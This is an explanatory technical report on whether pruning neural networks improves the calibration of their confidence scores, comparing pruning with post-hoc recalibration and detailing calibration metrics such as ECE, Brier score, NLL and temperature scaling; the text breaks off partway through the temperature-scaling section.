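# Does pruning improve the calibration of neural network confidence scores? Pruning compared with post-hoc calibration

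## Confidence, calibration and pruning

Pruning removes weights, or larger parts such as whole filters and layers, from a neural network so that it needs less memory and computation. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers disagree about how pruning affects calibration. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein, 2024) found that pruned image classifiers were often better calibrated than the originals, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that calibration got worse as attention layers were removed from two language models.

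People usually prune networks to run them on limited hardware. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) point out in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* that large networks need more memory and computation than phones and smart devices can easily supply. On such a device, the network's output often feeds into another step, which may depend on the network's confidence score. For example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and that a diagnosis network should pass its low-confidence cases to a doctor.

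Rules like these compare a probability with a threshold, and the right threshold follows from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. According to *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability of danger exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. That calculation assumes calibrated probabilities. If the cases scored just above 0.8 are dangerous only 60% of the time, raising the alarm leads to an average loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units, compared with 0.6 for staying silent, so the rule picks the worse action.

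*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) studies the effect of replacing a dense image classifier (the trained network before any pruning) with a sparse one of similar accuracy while keeping the same confidence threshold. The threshold is set so that the 10% of inputs on which the dense network is least confident go to a human reviewer. After the replacement, 7% to 10% of the accept-or-review decisions typically changed.

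### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each input, the last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true class.

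If a network gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87. Scaling all the logits by the same positive factor therefore changes calibration without changing accuracy, because it preserves their order but changes the gaps between them. Pruning can have roughly this effect. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) found that pruning a collision-warning model shrank its logits well before the model lost its ability to rank dangerous clips above safe ones.

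An accuracy check after pruning will miss such changes. Kim proves that, for any share of inputs between 0% and 100%, two classifiers can predict the same class on every input yet make opposite accept-or-review decisions on exactly that share. The theorem covers the worst case, not what pruned networks typically do, but it shows that matched accuracy doesn't guarantee the same decisions.

### Three forms of calibration

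Calibration with more than two classes has several definitions, which differ in how much of the probability vector they cover. Here, $Y$ is the true class, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{p}$ is the confidence and $p(X)$ is the full probability vector for input $X$.

- Top-label calibration looks only at the confidence: $P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{p} = c) = c$ for every value $c$. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.
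- Class-wise calibration looks at each class separately: $P(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = c) = c$ for every class $k$ and every $c$. Of all the inputs to which the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, a tenth should be cats, whether or not "cat" was the prediction.
- Full calibration looks at the vector as a whole: $P(Y = k \mid p(X) = q) = q_k$ for every class $k$ and every vector $q$. Among inputs that receive the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three classes should occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

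A fully calibrated classifier is also calibrated in the other two senses, but the reverse does not hold. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) shows how badly it fails, using an example with two equally common kinds of patient.

| Patient | Share of patients | Predicted disease | Confidence | How often the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 20% |
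| b | 50% | 2 | 0.6 | 100% |

Every prediction has confidence 0.6, and the accuracy over all patients is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, so top-label calibration holds exactly. But 0.6 is far too high for patients of kind a and far too low for patients of kind b. Full calibration fails because the two kinds receive different vectors (no vector can put 0.6 on both diseases), and disease 1 occurs in 20% of patients with the first vector instead of 60%. Class-wise calibration fails for the same reason.

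Milder versions occur in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas examined an ordinary image classifier's predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. Overall, accuracy closely matched confidence, but it was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another. The practical damage in this case was small because few predictions fell in that range, with nearly 92% having confidence above 0.9.

Class-wise calibration does not guarantee top-label calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions that are perfectly calibrated class by class, but only 7 of the 20 made with confidence 0.4 are correct.

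The names vary between papers. Silva Filho and colleagues call the top-label form "confidence calibration", and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms. Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label" for a stricter condition that requires the confidence to be right separately for each predicted class. Here "top-label calibration" always has the weaker meaning defined above.

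The weak form is more common in practice because the strong form is so hard to check. Gupta and Ramdas note that verifying full calibration becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes, since hardly any two inputs share the same probability vector. Most of this literature reports expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which measures only the top-label form. A low ECE is therefore good evidence for a rule that uses only the top-label confidence, but weaker evidence when the right action depends on an unlikely but grave outcome, such as a 5% chance of a tumour. The 2025 review identifies safety-critical uses of this kind as a case where full calibration could matter.

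A miscalibrated classifier is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence is below its accuracy. People who hope pruning will improve calibration mostly hope it will reduce overconfidence, but lowering confidence could worsen the calibration of a network that is already underconfident.

### How pruning works

Blalock and colleagues surveyed 81 pruning papers and found that nearly all the methods descend from one procedure:

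1. Train the dense network until it converges.
2. Give each weight, or each larger part, a score for how much it seems to matter.
3. Remove the parts with the lowest scores by setting their weights to zero.
4. Train the remaining weights further, with the zeros held in place, to recover lost accuracy. This step is fine-tuning.

Pruning turns a network $f(x; W)$ with weights $W$ into $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W'$ is the set of weights after fine-tuning. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps a tenth of its weights.

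Magnitude pruning uses the simplest score, a weight's absolute value. Other scores use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a part of the network were removed. Some methods compare scores only within a layer and remove the same fraction from each layer. Others rank all the weights in the network together, so some layers lose far more than others.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether pruning itself affects calibration. Mitra and colleagues, for example, trained their dense networks for 160 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fine-tuned the pruned ones for 40 more. In such a comparison, the pruned network has both fewer weights and more training, and either could have changed its confidence.

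Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters, channels or layers. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning save little time unless the device or its software can exploit them. Structured pruning produces a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary chips, but it is less flexible, and *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) notes that it typically gives lower accuracy than unstructured pruning at the same sparsity.

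Reported pruning percentages do not always refer to all the weights. When Zhou keeps 50% of the hidden units in certain layers, about 67% of the model's parameters remain. Mitra and colleagues define the filter-pruning ratio for one of their networks as the share of filters removed from selected layers in its first stage. Pruning 50% in either study therefore removes far fewer weights than 50% unstructured sparsity over the whole network.

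One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights in one step, while iterative pruning alternates smaller cuts with fine-tuning. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two iterative schedules. To reach 80% sparsity in four rounds, a constant schedule removes 20% of the original weights each round, while a geometric schedule removes about a third of the remaining weights. They found that one-shot pruning did better at low sparsity and iterative pruning did better at high sparsity. Papers on language models often use "one-shot" more narrowly, to mean pruning without any retraining, because retraining a large model takes a lot of compute.

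### Lottery tickets and sparse training

The procedure above prunes the network after training. Mitra and colleagues call this "post-hoc pruning", but the term is unrelated to post-hoc calibration. Two other methods also produce a sparse network.

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019 that dense networks often contain lottery tickets, sparse subnetworks that reach about the dense network's accuracy when trained from their original or early weights. To build one, Kim trains the dense network to completion, keeps the positions of the largest weights, resets those weights to their values before training (the pretrained values, if the network started from pretrained weights), and trains again with all other weights fixed at zero. This second round of training therefore starts without the weight values the dense network learned, whereas fine-tuning after ordinary pruning starts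 from those values and any overconfidence that came with them.

The remaining approach is to never train a dense network. Some methods choose the mask before training. SNIP, for example, scores each initial weight by its influence on the loss and removes the lowest-scoring weights in one step (*On the Opportunities of Green Computing*, 2023). Dynamic sparse training also starts sparse, but it changes the mask during training by dropping some connections and activating others. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) calls this sparse-to-sparse training and distinguishes it from dense-to-sparse methods, which start with all the weights and remove some during training.

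Experiments that prune a trained network test a different claim about calibration from experiments that train a sparse network from the start. If a network is better calibrated after pruning, removing weights (or the fine-tuning that follows) may have corrected a fault in the dense network. The fault may never have arisen in a network that was sparse from the start, so better calibration there is not evidence that pruning an existing network will help.

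### Two meanings of "calibration data"

Many pruning methods run data through the network to decide which weights to remove. Papers on pruning language models call this "calibration data", although it has no connection with confidence. *OBC-Prune* (2026) has "calibration" in its full title in this sense. The choice of data can matter a great deal. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) finds that a model pruned with mathematical text keeps far more of its mathematical ability than one pruned with general web text. In this report, "pruning sample" means the data used to decide what to prune, and "calibration set" means the held-out labelled data used to correct a finished network's probabilities.

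One study can use both kinds of data. Zhou ranks the units of the collision-warning model on 48 "calibration clips", which are a pruning sample, and later corrects the model's probabilities on separate validation data, which serve as a calibration set. In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) do not use their final calibration data until the pruned network is frozen, because the statistical guarantee they rely on holds only if those data had no part in choosing the network.

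### Two questions that are easily merged

Pruning could improve calibration in two senses. The pruned network might have lower calibration error than the dense network before either is recalibrated, or it might still have an advantage after both have been recalibrated. Recalibration here means post-hoc calibration, which corrects each network's probabilities with a function fitted on a calibration set. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one fitted number.

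The two questions can have different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dense network has an ECE of 0.08 and the pruned one 0.05, and that temperature scaling brings both to 0.015. Pruning improved calibration, but anyone with a calibration set could have improved it more by applying temperature scaling to the dense network. Mitra and colleagues compare the networks only without post-hoc calibration, so their result addresses only the first question.

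The first question matters to users who have no labelled data to spare or cannot alter the steps after the network. Kim defends this case on the grounds that recalibrating the replacement network changes the decision rule as well as the model, so an organisation may have to revalidate its review capacity and accepted risk. But a lower ECE does not guarantee that a pruned network is a safe substitute, because individual inputs can cross a fixed threshold even as the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. For users who would recalibrate any network before deploying it, only the second question matters.

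Answering the second question also requires a broader measure than calibration error. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the correct class. Shihab and colleagues make a related point with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Recalibration can achieve that rate for any pruned network, but a badly pruned one may need ten labels where another needs eight. Adjusting the temperature can't restore a distinction between classes that the pruned network no longer makes. This loss is called refinement error, the part of a proper scoring rule (a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities) that remains after perfect recalibration.

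When comparing a pruned network with a dense one, there is little reason to recalibrate only one of them. Post-hoc calibration needs only a classifier's predictions (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*), so it suits both networks. Comparing a recalibrated pruned network with an uncorrected dense one mixes the effects of pruning and recalibration, so the comparison can't isolate either.

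## How calibration error is measured

Top-label calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at every confidence level. Researchers cannot check this directly, because a network's confidences vary continuously. A test set might contain only one prediction with confidence 0.8137, and that prediction is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

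### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues split the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and put each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence. For each bin $B_m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its predictions that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar per bin. The bars of a calibrated classifier reach the diagonal, those of an overconfident one fall short of it, and those of an underconfident one rise above it. ECE averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

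$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 700 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 300 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.70. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.05. Over all 1,000 predictions, average confidence is 0.86 and accuracy is 0.84, a difference of only 0.02, because the second bin's underconfidence partly offsets the first bin's overconfidence. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, which prevents errors from offsetting between bins but also discards their direction. If pruning turned an overconfident network into an equally underconfident one, its ECE would not change, but comparing average confidence with accuracy would show the difference.

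When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it can't exceed the error rate. A very accurate network therefore has a low ECE even when it is overconfident in every bin. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44% for a network that reads house numbers, which had an error rate of 1.98%. They note that the ratio of ECE to error rate was similar on harder datasets.

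A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bar represents. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) recommend also plotting the distribution of confidences, since good calibration matters little at confidence levels the classifier rarely produces.

### Bins, sample size and bias

Errors of opposite sign can still cancel inside a bin. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.92, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.78, both averages are 0.85. The bin then adds nothing to ECE, although the confidence of every prediction is off by 0.10. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero and the true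 error is at least 0.49.

Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then measured its calibration error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. Their main measure was the root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and they found the same pattern with ECE.

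Small samples bias the ECE estimate upward. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, but chance will usually make it a few more or fewer. The accuracy in the bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, and the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.032. If every bin is like this one, the measured ECE will be about 0.03 even though the true calibration error is zero. With 10,000 predictions in each bin, it would be about 0.003.

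Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten trained image classifiers and generated artificial predictions from those curves. Because they knew the curves, they could compute the true error and compare it with the estimate. The bias grew as the true error shrank, so it is largest for the best-calibrated networks. Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer predictions in each bin. The number of bins that gave the least bias rose with the sample size.

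In a second simulation, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Many pruning studies use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, each with 10,000 test images. The simulated thresholds don't carry over exactly to a comparison of two networks on the same images, but they are a reason to distrust a difference in ECE of one percentage point on a test set of that size.

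The placement of the bins also matters. Fifteen equal-width bins are the most common choice, but many image classifiers are so confident that most of their predictions land in the top bin, leaving the lower ones nearly empty. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that they consistently gave less bias, especially on the CIFAR datasets, where confidences are most skewed. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared how consistently different versions of the measure ranked recalibration methods on one CIFAR-10 network. The average rank correlation was 0.59 for versions with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins.

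The ECE estimates for a dense network and its pruned version can be biased by different amounts. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 100 predictions, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.017 at confidence 0.95 but 0.039 at confidence 0.6. If pruning lowers a network's confidence, sampling noise will inflate its ECE more, making the pruned network look worse than it is. Cancellation within wide bins could favour either network. A comparison is therefore more convincing if it holds with both kinds of bins and with several bin numbers.

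### Maximum, class-wise, debiased and smooth calibration error

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, rather than the weighted average of the gaps. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. MCE is very sensitive to sparse bins. If a bin contains one prediction with confidence 0.5, its gap is 0.5 whether that prediction is right or wrong.

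Class-wise calibration error, also known as static calibration error, uses the probabilities of all $K$ classes instead of only the largest. *Calibration of Deep Learning Classification Models in fNIRS* (2024), a study of classifiers for a light-based method of measuring brain activity, computes a separate ECE for each class and averages the results:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1 + \text{ECE}_2 + \dots + \text{ECE}_K}{K}$$

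Computing $\text{ECE}_k$ means sorting all inputs into bins by their predicted probability for class $k$, then comparing each bin's average probability with the fraction of its inputs that belong to class $k$. SCE shrinks as the number of classes grows, because most of the $K$ probabilities for any input are close to zero, which keeps the gaps small too. An SCE of 0.01 is therefore much worse with 1,000 classes than with ten.

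Adaptive calibration error (ACE) does the same with equal-mass bins, but published formulas for it differ. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), ACE is the plain average of the gaps over all classes and bins. The formula in the fNIRS study also multiplies each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. With $R$ equal-mass bins, that share is $1/R$, so the same network gets a value $R$ times smaller. With 15 bins, the ACE values in two papers may thus differ by a factor of 15 because of the formula alone.

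The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, corrects for small samples. It applies to squared gaps. In the bin of 100 predictions above, the true gap is zero, but the expected squared gap is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016, purely from chance. The estimator subtracts an estimate of this variance from each bin's squared gap. If $\hat{y}_b$ is the accuracy in bin $b$, $n_b$ the number of predictions in it and $s_b$ the confidence that all of them share, the estimate is

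$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(s_b - \hat{y}_b)^2 - \frac{\hat{y}_b(1-\hat{y}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions the corrected estimator needs for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected estimator needs a number proportional to the bin count. The correction removes noise but doesn't undo cancellation within bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that the corrected estimator worked best for nearly calibrated models. For less well calibrated ones, they preferred their own method, which divides predictions equally among the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

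Smooth calibration error addresses a different defect: tiny changes in the predictions can cause huge changes in ECE. For example, a yes-or-no classifier that gives probability 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated when half the answers are yes. If the probability drops to 0.499 for every input whose answer is yes and rises to 0.501 for every input whose answer is no, the exact calibration error jumps from 0 to about 0.5. ECE with ten equal-width bins also jumps, because 0.5 is a bin boundary. With 15 bins, 0.5 falls inside a bin, so ECE stays at zero.

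Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average in which nearby predictions count more than distant ones. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$ (1 or 0) and a forecast $f$, their measure at smoothing width $\sigma$ is

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[K_\sigma(t,f)\,(y-f)]\,\bigr|\,dt$$

where $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. A wider curve never gives a larger value, so there is exactly one width at which the measure equals the width itself, and Błasiok and Nakkiran take that value as the result. The user has no setting to choose. They prove that the result is at least half the distance to calibration and at most twice its square root. This distance is roughly how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example, a move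 of 0.001 is enough, so smooth calibration error can't exceed about 0.06.

For a classifier with many classes, the outcome is usually whether the top prediction is correct. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that smooth ECE still leaves out the probabilities of the other classes and can give a good score to a classifier that always makes the same forecast. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, an older measure with a fixed width of 0.01 is also called "smooth ECE", and "SCE" can stand for either smooth or static calibration error.

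The jumps in binned ECE may matter less in practice than in theory. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on pretrained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close together. Chidambaram and Ge found the same for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, whose binned and smooth ECE were both 0.094. The choice between ECE and ACE made a larger difference for this network. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.026 and its ACE was 0.055.

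### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

None of these measures depends on how well a classifier tells one class from another. Proper scoring rules do. The two most common ones compare the whole probability vector $p$ with the true class $y$. If $Y$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 elsewhere, they are

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - Y_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{NLL} = -\log p_y$$

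averaged over the test set, with lower values better. The Brier score ranges from 0 to 2. NLL has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the classifier gives the true class a probability of zero, which is why Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score in *CalArena*, where they rank recalibration methods by how much they reduce it.

To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose the true class of an input is random, with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. For each class, $Y_k$ is 1 with probability $q_k$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared difference is

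$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is smallest when $p_k = q_k$, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, because a classifier that outputs the true probabilities for every input could get no better an ECE than one that always outputs the overall class frequencies.

The same identity splits the score in two. Collect all the inputs that receive a particular vector $p$, and let $C_k$ be the frequency of class $k$ among them. For this group, $C$ plays the role of $q$. Averaging over all the groups gives

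$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{Brier}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k (p_k - C_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k C_k(1-C_k)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration part is zero if the classifier is fully calibrated. The refinement part is zero only if the vector $p$ always determines the true class, and it is large when inputs of many different classes receive the same vector. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives such a split for every strictly proper score. For NLL, the calibration part is the average of $\sum_k C_k \log(C_k/p_k)$, and the refinement part is the average entropy, $-\sum_k C_k \log C_k$.

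Perfect recalibration would replace each vector $p$ with the observed frequencies $C$, which removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define both errors without bins. Calibration error is the largest reduction in the score that any function applied to the probabilities can achieve, and refinement error is the score that remains. In practice, the paper estimates refinement error as the score after temperature scaling. This estimate tends to be too high because a single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, but it still provides a direct test of whether a pruned network keeps an advantage after recalibration.

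The total score alone isn't enough to answer that question. As Bröcker notes, a forecaster with more information can get a worse score than one with less if its probabilities are badly calibrated. A pruned network might therefore have a better Brier score than the dense one before recalibration but a worse one afterwards. Further training can also change calibration error and refinement error separately. When Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times, so fine-tuning after pruning could reduce one and increase the other.

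Chidambaram and Ge prove that, among errors that average some power of the gap, only the squared version can be the calibration part of a score of this kind. ECE averages the gap without squaring it, so subtracting ECE from the Brier score doesn't give the refinement error. They also prove that the squared top-label error never exceeds the full calibration part, so it can understate miscalibration but not overstate it.

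Their experiment with the vision transformer shows the effect of optimizing only for calibration. They measured the network's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images, then used that accuracy as the confidence for every prediction on another 40,000 images. They kept the predicted classes the same and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
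|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| With temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every input | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence gives by far the lowest ECE, but it can't help decide which images to send to a human reviewer. Both proper scores reveal this problem, but accuracy doesn't, because all three versions predict the same classes. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential calibration papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE, although they don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

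### A collapsed network with a lower ECE

Pruning usually changes accuracy too, which makes top-label measures even harder to compare. In an invented problem with ten equally common classes, a dense network gives 80% of inputs a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 90% of them. It gives the other 20% a confidence of 0.60 and is right on 45%. After severe pruning, the network gives every input a confidence of 0.12 and is right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Both networks spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, and when either is wrong, each of those nine is equally likely to be the true class.

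The dense network has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The collapsed network has an ECE of 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so pruning appears to have greatly improved calibration.

Some studies also compute a Brier score for the event "the top prediction is correct". By the identity above, the expected score for a group with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$ is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The dense network's two groups score 0.0925 and 0.27, for a weighted average of 0.128. The collapsed network scores 0.0004 + 0.09, or about 0.090. Its score is also lower, and therefore better, on this measure, even though the measure is proper for that event.

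The full Brier score reverses the ranking. At confidence 0.95, a correct prediction by the dense network scores about 0.003 (0.05² for the true class plus nine tiny terms), and a wrong one scores about 1.89. Predictions at this confidence are 90% accurate, so their average score is 0.192. Predictions at confidence 0.60 average 0.789. Over the whole test set, the dense network averages 0.311 and the collapsed network 0.900.

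| Measure | Dense | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Brier score of "top prediction correct" | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| Full Brier score | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| Calibration part | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| Refinement part | 0.304 | 0.900 |
| NLL | 0.84 | 2.30 |

Giving all ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every input would also produce a Brier score of 0.900, so the collapsed network's probabilities contain no information about the class. Its better calibration lowers the Brier score by only 0.007, while its loss of refinement raises the score by 0.596. Recalibrating the dense network would improve calibration by the same amount without losing refinement.

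Class-wise error doesn't help here, because it is lower for the collapsed network (0.004) than for the dense one (0.014). These values assume bins narrow enough to separate the collapsed network's probability of 0.12 for the predicted class from the 0.098 it assigns to each other class. With 15 equal-width bins, both probabilities fall in the same bin. If the collapsed network also predicts each class equally often, their errors cancel and the class-wise error is exactly zero.

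The Brier score of "top prediction correct" is not a fair way to compare the networks because the event being forecast is different for each one. The dense network is right 81% of the time, so forecasting 0.81 for every input would score 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154. The same strategy would get a better score, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090, for the collapsed network, because that network is right only 10% of the time and such rare successes are easier to forecast. The full Brier score avoids this problem because both networks forecast the same thing, the true class of each input.

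Chidambaram and Ge prove that a classifier that is always wrong, with confidence just above $1/K$, has a top-label squared error that approaches zero as the number of classes $K$ grows, while its full Brier score stays large. They found this top-label score used in a survey of methods for getting language models to state their confidence.

Top-label measures are still useful when accuracies differ, because they show whether a network's confidence is roughly right, which matters to anyone who relies on it without recalibrating. They can't show which of two networks gives better probabilities. This problem arises with any loss of accuracy, not just a complete collapse, because the loss changes the event that the confidence refers to.

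### What a study should report

A study that claims pruning improves calibration should report accuracy, average confidence and calibration error for both the dense and pruned networks, so that readers can tell whether pruning corrected overconfidence or caused underconfidence. It should also state the number of bins, whether they are equal-width or equal-mass, and the size of the test set. The exact formula is worth giving for any variant other than standard ECE. A study that fits a temperature or another setting to minimise one calibration measure needs to report others too. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* found that ECE strongly favoured networks whose temperature had been tuned on a similar measure.

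The study also needs a proper score, either Brier or NLL, computed on the probabilities of all the classes. Reporting this score for both networks, before and after recalibration, approximately separates pruning's effect on calibration from its effect on refinement. The study needs to define "Brier score", since the term can mean either the score over all classes or the score for whether the top prediction is correct.

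Finally, the results should include a measure of their uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their test data to put 90% intervals around their calibration errors. Resampling shows how much the result depends on the choice of test images, but it doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE or show how much the result depends on chance in training. Two dense networks trained from different random starting weights can differ in calibration even before pruning. Repeating both training and pruning several times, and comparing each pruned network with the dense network it came from, keeps that variation from being mistaken for an effect of pruning.

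## How post-hoc calibration methods work

A post-hoc calibration method corrects a classifier's probabilities without changing the classifier. Every method follows the same steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights and run it on the calibration set.
2. From a chosen family of functions, find the function $g$ that turns the network's outputs into the best predictions of the labels. "Best" usually means the lowest NLL.
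3. For each new input $x$, compute the network's output $f(x)$ and report $g(f(x))$ instead.

The training data is unsuitable for step 2 because large networks often classify nearly all of it correctly, which makes even extreme confidence look justified. Guo and colleagues use a held-out validation set, which can be the same one used to choose the training settings. They assume this set comes from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive later.

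Calibration sets are usually small because most labelled data goes into training. A method with many parameters may therefore fit noise in the calibration set, but one with few may be unable to make the right correction. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

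$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperatures above 1 lower the network's confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. As $T$ grows, every class's probability approaches $1/K$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top class takes all the probability. For an input with logits 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1.67 has this effect:

| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities |
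|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 |
| 1.67 | 2.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.80, 0.13, 0.07 |

Because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, neither the predicted classes nor the accuracy can change.

However, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose one input has probabilities (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) and another has (0.69, 0.31, 0). The first has the higher confidence, but at $T = 2$ its confidence drops to 0.55, while the second's drops only to 0.60. A rule that sends the least confident 10% of inputs to a human reviewer might therefore pick different inputs after temperature scaling. With only two classes, the ranking stays the same.

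To find $T$, Guo and colleagues minimise the NLL over the $n$ calibration examples, where $y_i$ is the true class of example $i$:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

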